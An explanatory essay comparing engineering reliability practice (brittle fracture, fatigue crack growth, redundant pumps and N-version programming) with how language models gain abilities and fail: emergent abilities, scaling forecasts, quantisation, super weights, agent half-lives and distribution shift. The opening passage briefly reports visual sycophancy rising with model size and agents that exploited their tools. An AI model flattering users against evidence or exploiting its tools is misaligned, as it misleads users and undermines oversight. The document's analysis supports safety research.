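Size can also change the kind of failure. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison of two models that answer questions about pictures, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Language shortcuts, in which a model relies on the text instead of the picture, fell from 27.5 per cent in the smaller model to 4.7 per cent in the larger. Visual sycophancy, in which a model goes along with the user despite what the picture shows, rose from 72.4 to 95.3 per cent. The figures add up to about 100 at each size, so they are probably shares of the same total, and the rise in sycophancy may not show much about how often the model fails overall.

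When the numbers can't match, the developer needs a correction like Froude's calculation of friction. That requires knowing what causes the behaviour and how the cause changes with size, and no comparable correction exists for the agents that exploited their tools. Full-scale trials are easier to arrange, since every new large model provides one. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before training large models, and hoped others would do the same. If developers also did this for unwanted behaviour, they would at least learn which small-model tests had been accurate.

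## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Steel that bends when it is warm can shatter when it is cold. Engineers measure this change with the Charpy test, in which a swinging pendulum breaks a small notched bar. The height the pendulum reaches afterwards shows how much energy the bar absorbed. Ordinary structural steel might absorb more than 100 joules at room temperature and fewer than 10 at −60°C, with most of the drop occurring within a few tens of degrees. During the Second World War, some welded American ships broke in two, partly because their steel was brittle in cold water.

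Engineers can plan for this jump because they know that temperature controls it. They break samples of candidate steels at a range of temperatures and choose a steel that turns brittle only well below the coldest conditions it will meet. They can also track the threshold when it moves. In a reactor, neutrons gradually raise the temperature at which the vessel's steel turns brittle, so operators keep samples of the steel closer to the core, where they age faster than the vessel wall, and break some at intervals. Small samples don't behave exactly like a thick plate, so engineers add a margin.

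### The claim of 2022 and the reply of 2023

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not be enough to predict it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero at three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

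A model's failure at a task could also lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about larger models. GPT-3 performed at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign they had proposed.

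In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
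|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model got each token right 50 per cent of the time, only one answer in a thousand would be correct, and the model would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic roughly followed the pattern that independence would predict. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sharp curves became gradual. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They could test only four sizes, with nothing between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and any improvement across such a gap looks steep on a graph.

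They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. This is weaker evidence, because if most of the tests used those scores, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

### What a smoother score leaves open

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They measured the loss on six of the tasks and found that it improved even while the scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't predict from this how large a model had to be for the scores to rise. To make a forecast, a developer has to choose the smooth measure in advance, extend its curve to the next model and convert the result into a score. In the ten-token example, predicting 95 per cent accuracy per token when the true figure is 90 gives a forecast of 60 per cent instead of 35. *Relative-Based Scaling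 Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) confirms that longer answers make the rise sharper. With 100 tokens, whole-answer accuracy goes from 37 to 90 per cent as accuracy per token goes from 99 to 99.9.

The harm a model can do may also depend on whether it completes a whole task, which is what an all-or-nothing score measures. Suppose that breaking into a computer takes ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 80 to 99 per cent, the attacker's chance of success rises from 11 to 90 per cent. Plotting the accuracy per step would give a smoother curve but would not reduce the risk to victims.

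On some tasks, switching to a smoother score doesn't remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam against training loss. Accuracy, the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities) and the probability of the correct choice all began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that switching to the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks, so the effect of the score seems to vary with the task. If the continuous score is flat too, forecasters have no trend to extend.

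### Identical training runs with different results

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned to add the longer numbers. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

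Suppose a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one scores 0. If 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes, the average score rises steadily from 18 to 72. A developer who trained one model at each size might see scores of 0, 0, 90 and 90, and conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size. In the addition experiment, successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer (a head is a unit that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on). The success rate passed half only at larger sizes.

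Zhao and colleagues also tested the half-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, each with its last attention layer and output layer reset to different random values, and trained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies scored near zero. At 10 per cent the copies split into two clusters, and above 20 per cent they all scored around chance or better. The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss (p < 0.001), so the all-or-nothing score had not created it. But scores in the better cluster started at 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, so the copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, and much less in what they knew.

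In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in models trained normally from the start. They examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. When a model did learn, the probability it gave the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000.

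At the time of the jump, several of the network's attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the previous token or the one to copy. When the researchers imposed the later version's attention patterns on 16 heads of the earlier version, they recovered most of the improvement. They tested single prompts on small models, so the result doesn't show how a complicated skill develops in a large one.

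A new training run can turn out differently from an old one even when it reuses the same seed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all the starting values again. An engineer can break many bars from one plate to find its threshold and the scatter around it. Doing the same for a language model would require many full training runs, which nobody can afford at the largest sizes. The scatter shrinks, though, once a model is large enough that nearly every run succeeds.

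### Forecasting a threshold

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), researchers tried to forecast an ability from models that did not yet have it. They found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models do it, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further towards weak models. They fitted this shift with

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

where E is the training loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are fitted constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to estimate when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

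Snell and colleagues used versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when larger models would pass the threshold on four tests. The forecasts succeeded for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much computation on MMLU and 3.9 times on school maths problems, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on tests of grammar and everyday reasoning. A forecast counted as successful if its error in the loss was below 0.1. By the corrected scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens would need about six times the computation to lower its loss by 0.1. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error, measured in computation, was larger than the distance it predicted ahead, although the best forecasts had errors well below the limit. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their method predicts much less far ahead than the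 thousandfold increase in computation OpenAI reported for skills that small models already had.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast test scores directly from training computation C. They fitted

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. Schaeffer's argument leads to a formula of the same form, and it can produce a steep rise without any break. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 1 per cent, four successive tenfold increases in computation give about 10, 31, 56 and 75 per cent. On 12 tests, the forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more computation were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on school maths.

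However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance, and found them reliable only beyond a certain amount of computation that differed between tasks. The curves are useful once an ability has started to appear, but developers can't use them to predict when that will happen. Developers can detect an ability earlier by measuring much smaller success rates. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which estimates tiny probabilities of solving a problem and extrapolates them from small models to larger ones.

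The most precise forecasts so far concern a single skill within a training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. Induction, the skill of finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it, appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. An attention head that attends to the previous token always formed first, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the run. The loss also tracked which runs would learn the skill sooner, but with a lead of only 50 steps.

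Howe set a forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new runs. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the warning and the skill, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, which predicted that the skill would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the warning came. The new rule was correct in all five runs at another new learning rate.

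The warning sign could also give false alarms. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the sign appeared in all 10 runs in which Howe had made induction impossible to learn. A rule that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms. A developer using this method on a frontier model would need to know the precursor of each dangerous ability and have comparison runs that could not learn that ability. Howe acknowledges that nobody knows the precursor for most such abilities.

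Model size may not determine when an ability appears. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used batch size and the length of text processed at once to predict when induction would appear in 35 models, and found that model size made no difference. For abilities in general, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists forecasting a threshold from small models as an open problem.

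### Jumps after the main training

Developers and users can also change what a model does without making it larger. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps. It improved answers to maths problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Anyone who had tested such a model before researchers found the technique would have underestimated its ability at maths. Similarly, fine-tuning on instructions improved performance on unfamiliar tasks in models with about 100 billion parameters, but worsened it in models with 8 billion or fewer.

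Letting a model try many times can have a similar effect. If a model solves a programming problem in 2 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. A user benefits if the right answer is easy to recognise, for example by running the program. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to include the number of attempts as well as training computation. Its predictions for held-out programming results were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, so this kind of gain is fairly predictable once someone has measured the model.

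Changes between releases are harder to anticipate. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 49 models on emotional-support conversations. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for holding back unwanted advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over all nine measures fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score for holding back advice by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. GPT-5 therefore still had the ability, and a change in post-training probably explains why it gave more unwanted advice by default. Other language models did the scoring, and their ratings agreed only weakly with people's, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

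### Which jump matters for a safety claim

Safety claims about misuse concern what people can do with a model, so a jump in users' success matters most. This can happen while the model's accuracy per step improves smoothly, as in the ten-step attack, or when users discover a better prompt for an unchanged model. For a model that acts on its own, the jump that matters most is in how often it completes the whole harmful task. A jump inside the network matters mainly because it can remove the warning that gradual improvement would have given. A jump that exists only in a test score matters if the harm requires the same all-or-nothing success as the test.

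A developer could keep a safety margin, as steel engineers do, by testing under conditions more favourable to the ability than normal use. Snell and colleagues' results suggest fine-tuning partly trained versions of the model on the dangerous task, because the ability should appear in them before it appears in normal use. This gives a lead of only two to four times the computation, so the developer would have to repeat the test about every time the computation doubled. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that must combine many skills. Each ability may also have its own threshold, so the developer has to know which abilities to test. Wei and colleagues doubted that anyone knew everything that language models could be prompted to do.

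## Metal fatigue compared with how networks fail

Pressurising an airliner's cabin stretches its metal skin slightly. One stretch won't break the skin, but thousands can start a crack and make it grow, which engineers call metal fatigue. Designers once dealt with fatigue by retiring parts before they expected cracks to form. But in 1969 a US Air Force F-111 with only about 100 flying hours lost a wing because a steel fitting had left the factory with a crack in it. The Air Force later adopted damage tolerance, a method in which engineers assume that every critical part already contains a crack, calculate how fast it will grow, and schedule inspections often enough to find it before the part fails.

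### From crack growth to an inspection date

The FAA's *Damage Tolerance Assessment Handbook*, from the US aviation regulator, covers several rules for crack growth. The best known is Paris's law, which the engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues proposed in the early 1960s:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is half the crack's length, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants that engineers measure for each alloy. ΔK describes how much the stress around the crack's tip rises and falls in each cycle. For a crack in the middle of a wide sheet, it is Δσ√(πa), where Δσ is the change in stress away from the crack. A longer crack has a larger ΔK, so it grows faster.

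Typical values for an aluminium alloy are m = 3 and C = 10⁻¹⁰, with lengths in metres and stresses in megapascals. Suppose that every flight raises the stress in the skin by 100 megapascals and that inspectors can reliably find a crack once a reaches 5 millimetres. If the alloy fractures when Δσ√(πa) reaches 35, the critical value of a is (35/100)²/π, or about 39 millimetres. Integrating Paris's law between the two sizes gives

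N = 2/(C(Δσ√π)³) × (1/√0.005 − 1/√0.039) ≈ 32,600 flights

The crack takes about 14,900 flights to grow from 5 to 10 millimetres, 10,500 to grow from 10 to 20, and 7,200 to grow from 20 to 39.

A common rule is to inspect at least twice in that time, which here means every 16,300 flights. The margin matters because the growth rate depends on the cube of the stress. If the real stress were 20 per cent higher than the engineer assumed, the crack would become critical after about 16,800 flights, and the inspectors would only just catch it. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of a handbook for aircraft designers, requires a cracked structure to survive for longer than the planned interval. The typical intervals it lists range from one flight, for damage evident in the air, to a quarter of the design lifetime, for damage that only a workshop can find. A part that nobody can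 inspect has to last the whole design lifetime with its assumed crack.

Damage tolerance needs a precursor that inspectors can measure, a known law for its growth, and enough time to act between detection and failure. The method can fail if the growth law doesn't fit the damage. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof when many small cracks along a row of rivets joined, which a calculation for one isolated crack would not have predicted.

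### Parameters don't wear out, but the inputs change

Using a language model doesn't change its parameters, so a copy that runs for ten years still has the parameters it started with. But by then its users will be asking about different things. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those its developers trained or tested it on.

Early evidence suggested that the effects of a shift in the data might be predictable. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on familiar data and on shifted data, such as new satellite or wildlife photographs. Accuracy on the two was strongly correlated, so the classifiers that did best on the familiar data generally did best on the shifted data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for images of tissue samples.

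Later, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reported cases where the correlation reverses. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features of the inputs, are enough to cause this. Even where the correlation holds, it is a pattern across many models facing one shift. A tester needs labelled examples of the new data to fit the line, so the line gives little warning about a shift that has not happened yet.

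*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measured something closer to a growth rate. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's web text and tested it on the text of every other year. A model's extra loss, relative to the model trained on the test year, grew smoothly with the gap between the two years. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year, as is the case for every model in use.

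They also tested 19 open models on 12 dated collections of tasks, such as classifying patents or rating software flaws. The older a score was, the worse it predicted the next period's score. On one set of programming problems, the typical error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the last score was twelve months old instead of one. A developer who has measured how this error grows can use it to decide when to re-test a model, much as an aircraft engineer uses crack growth to schedule inspections.

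Unlike a crack, which only gets longer, a model's score can rise or fall. The same two GPT-5.6 models did worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers but better on questions about more recent news. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models scored lower on recent puzzles than on those posted in 2020 or earlier, but the drop ranged from 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7. Both of those models had training data extending to June 2026, so the recent puzzles were not simply too new for them. Memorised answers may have inflated some of the older scores, and some of the recent puzzles may have been harder.

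User prompts can differ more between groups of users than over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared small models fine-tuned on real prompts from one period, place or group of users with models fine-tuned on prompts from the setting where both would be used. Judged by another language model, the mismatched model lost 73 per cent of the comparisons on average, and 88 per cent when the mismatch was between user groups. These figures show how much a developer could gain by retraining, not how often the old model was wrong. They still matter for a safety case, because a model can move to a new group of users in a day, with no period of slow growth in which to notice the problem.

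### Damage to the network itself

Developers deliberately damage networks to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Pruning removes parameters or whole layers, and quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits.

Moderate pruning often does moderate harm. *PIP* (2025) reports the perplexity of pruned models, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 17 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Removing 12.5 per cent of a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its perplexity from 16.9 to 20.4. Removing 20.8 per cent raised it to 38.7, and removing 29.2 per cent raised it to 98.9. A developer who pruned in small steps and tested after each one would see the damage accelerating.

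An average score can hide a large loss on one kind of task. A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) removed 10 per cent of the experts from a model with 122 billion parameters. The mean score over eight tests fell only from 46.8 to 44.7, but the score on one test of factual knowledge fell from 30.2 to 20.6.

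Quantisation tends to reduce accuracy gradually down to a certain precision and then abruptly. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), models lost accuracy slowly between 16 and 4 bits but scored zero at 2 bits. The correct answer usually stayed among the model's top five choices at 4 bits but fell to a rank in the thousands at 2 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) found a similar sharp drop between 3 and 2 bits in three Polish-focused models, although their success rates at 8 bits ranged from 19 to 81 per cent.

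The number of bits does not reliably predict the damage, though. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on questions about patients' records. The model answered 95.3 per cent correctly at full precision and 92.1 per cent at 4 bits, but only 65.1 per cent at 8 bits. Testing only the 4-bit version would have suggested that the 8-bit version was safer. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the damage also depended on the model's size, the method and the task.

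The most extreme departure from gradual damage comes from removing a single parameter. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one of Llama-7B's nearly 7 billion parameters to zero. For comparison, they kept that parameter and removed the 7,000 largest others.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
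| One super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large parameters removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Removing the super weight reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing and made the model write gibberish. The parameter sits in an early layer, where it amplifies a signal into an enormous value that the later layers carry forward. Without it, the model gives far too much probability to words such as "the". Restoring only that value recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the parameter must also affect the model in other ways.

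Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five others they removed the two largest parameters of a certain type and saw no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues had searched for extreme signals inside the network, and the super weight they found in Llama-7B was not its largest parameter. But the vulnerability does differ between designs. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing one dominant channel (one position in the vector that passes between layers) made LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly, while removing the strongest channel of Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy only slightly.

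Mixture-of-experts models have a larger version of the same weakness. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 10 of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts, and its average score on hard reasoning tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8. Removing experts at random left the average at 75.5. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 of the 6,144 experts were critical, and *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found the same three in that model and in a later release.

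When DeepSeek-R1 was damaged, its perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, but it went from solving most of the competition maths problems to solving none. A developer who monitored only the loss would have thought the damage was moderate.

Aircraft also have parts whose failure is catastrophic, such as the F-111's wing fitting, and engineers find them by tracing how loads pass through the structure. Developers can look for super weights by running a single prompt and recording where extreme values appear, then store those parameters at full precision. They also choose when to compress a model, so they have time to test it before release. They therefore meet two of damage tolerance's three requirements but lack the third, a law for how much further compression the model can take.

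### Failure in the middle of a long task

An agent can also fail partway through a job, and here researchers have proposed something like a law. The research organisation METR gives agents software and research tasks and records how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a constant hazard rate roughly explained the results. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute for an agent that has not failed yet, with minutes measured by how long a human would need. If it is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

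S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 8 hours would complete half of all 8-hour tasks, a quarter of 16-hour tasks and 3 per cent of 40-hour tasks. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about 7 minutes. The model makes sense if a task is a chain of steps, each with the same chance of an error from which the agent can't recover.

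*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same formula to a collection of mathematical programming problems and reported that real models came surprisingly close to it. But in February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis for METR's tasks in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve has an extra parameter k, which is below 1 if the hazard falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. Fits to METR's data gave values of about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the agent in the example would complete 16 per cent of 40-hour tasks instead of 3 per cent, but its 99 per cent limit would shrink from 7 minutes to about 25 seconds. Ord warned that another curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a limit about 20 times higher.

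Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such fits cannot be used to determine how the hazard changes during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that an agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the rest. Its average success rate falls to 28 per cent on 4-hour tasks and 13 per cent on 8-hour tasks. The decline slows even though the hazard is constant within each task, because nearly all the successes on 8-hour tasks are on the easier ones.

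Running the agent twice on each task can test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance of succeeding both times equals the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, the hazard did not appear to fall for any model, and it appeared to rise for many of the best ones. The result depended on the choice of tasks, however. In the newer of METR's two datasets, 9 of the 10 best models had a significantly rising hazard over all tasks, but none did when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

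Both kinds of analysis assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of small sums in which each step used the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. The drop appeared in all four experiments and was larger in a second model. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in the second model.

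This result comes from two fairly small models doing artificial sums, rather than from agents doing real work, but it still undermines the comparison with Paris's law. A crack's growth rate depends on its present length and load, regardless of the service life the airline has planned, whereas a model's error rate on step 20 can depend on how many steps the user has asked for.

In the same experiments, the errors on steps 25 to 48 fell back to the short-task level when the model received those steps as a new task with the correct intermediate result. This suggests that inspection could be useful even without a growth law. An agent with a half-life of 8 hours completes each hour of work 92 per cent of the time. If someone could check the work every hour and have the agent redo any hour that failed, it would finish nearly every 8-hour task with about 9 per cent more work. This works only if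 the check catches the error and the agent has done nothing irreversible in that hour.

### Do reasoning models collapse?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made a more pessimistic claim about reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. It compared them with ordinary models on puzzles of adjustable size. Ordinary models did as well or better on simple puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on the largest. The paper interpreted this as evidence of a fundamental limit that extra reasoning only postpones.

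Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that a full list of moves for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles was longer than the models could write. Models could write a short program to print the moves when asked for one.

The half-life model is another reason for caution. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the task. A network that got 99.9 per cent of moves right would solve 88 per cent of puzzles with 7 discs, 36 per cent with 10 and 2 per cent with 12. On a graph this looks like a collapse at a threshold, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scores made abilities seem to jump in Schaeffer's analysis. Length can't be the whole explanation, because one network handled 31-move towers but failed 11-move river crossings. Either way, anyone relying on the answer faces the same danger, because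 good results at 7 discs are a poor guide to results at 12.

### Looking for a visible crack

The model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its answer, falls when quantisation does moderate damage, often before the correct answer drops out of the top few. When a super weight is removed, confidence falls at the same moment as everything else. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is" to complete, the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged one gave its top choice, "the", only 9.0 per cent. Such a drop would help an operator to stop a broken model, but it would not give early warning of the failure.

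A model's confidence is also useful only if it matches how often the model is right, and that match doesn't reliably improve with size. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), larger models at 4, 8 and 16 bits were more accurate, but their uncertainty estimates were worse. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reported that quantisation lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points in five models but changed the kinds of failure.

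The probability of a particular harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast rare behaviour, is a better candidate. Testers can detect it while it is still tiny, as inspectors can find a short crack. However, they have to know which answer to look for, and its probability can jump from one request to the next instead of growing gradually.

Shift detectors look at the inputs instead. Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 old and 1,000 new prompts on a scale where 1 means no difference and values near 0 mean a very large one. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places averaged 0.05. Over time, the measured shift and the models' losses grew together. Measuring the shift did not require correct answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes another way to do without them, by estimating accuracy on new data from how often pairs of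 models agree. The estimates were good for ordinary shifts but went wrong when the models had learned a misleading cue, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object.

The shift can also make the detector meant to catch it less reliable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that detectors that read a model's internal signals perform poorly on long texts and extended conversations. An ultrasonic crack detector doesn't have this problem, because its operation doesn't depend on the condition of the wing it scans. Even a good shift detector would show only that the prompts had changed, not whether the model was doing worse, as the two GPT-5.6 results illustrate. Developers could reasonably use one to decide when to test again, but a detector that needs 1,000 new prompts to detect a shift can't protect anyone from a failure on the first.

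## Redundant programs that fail together: the Knight–Leveson experiment and its 2026 repeat

When engineers can't detect a failure before it happens, they often install a spare. Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which could cool it alone, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. As with the two steel bars, if the failures were independent, both pumps would fail only once in a million demands. But both may draw power from one switchboard, or a technician may have left a valve closed on each. Then, when one pump fails, the other is much more likely to fail too, and multiplying the two probabilities underestimates how often both will fail.

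Engineers can correct for this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps. If each pump fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 10 per cent, the chance that a shared cause disables both pumps is 1 in 10,000, and coincidence adds less than one in a million. The pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the pumps failed independently. A third pump exposed to the same causes would hardly help, but running the pumps' cables along separate routes might, as engineers learned from the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant.

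A spare copy of a program doesn't protect against a design fault, because it fails on the same inputs as the original. In N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in the 1970s, separate teams write N programs from one specification. A computer runs all of them on each input and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways used a pair for signalling, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates expected voting to replace much of the testing, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

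### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of the same anti-missile program. The program had to check radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every version. The researchers ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

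Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. At least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, whereas about 0.5 would be expected from the published failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

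Programmers at both universities had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but rounding can produce the wrong answer when the angles are nearly equal. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

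### The critics' objections

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students at UCLA rejected these findings. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that students working without a prescribed method had written poor programs, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they granted that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs. The critics also considered 200 tests inadequate, but those tests were used only to select programs for the experiment, after the students had done their own testing.

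Another objection was that the experiment's six-page specification left little room for diverse solutions. Knight and Leveson answered that the specification was short because it let the programmers choose their own algorithms. The 64-page specification in a later UCLA study prescribed many of the algorithms, which probably made those programs more alike.

The critics pointed out that the same UCLA study had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults, even in unrelated parts of the code, can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA researchers had not tested for this. A NASA-led group tested for it on 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. I think this is the most convincing reply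 because it tests the critics' own explanation.

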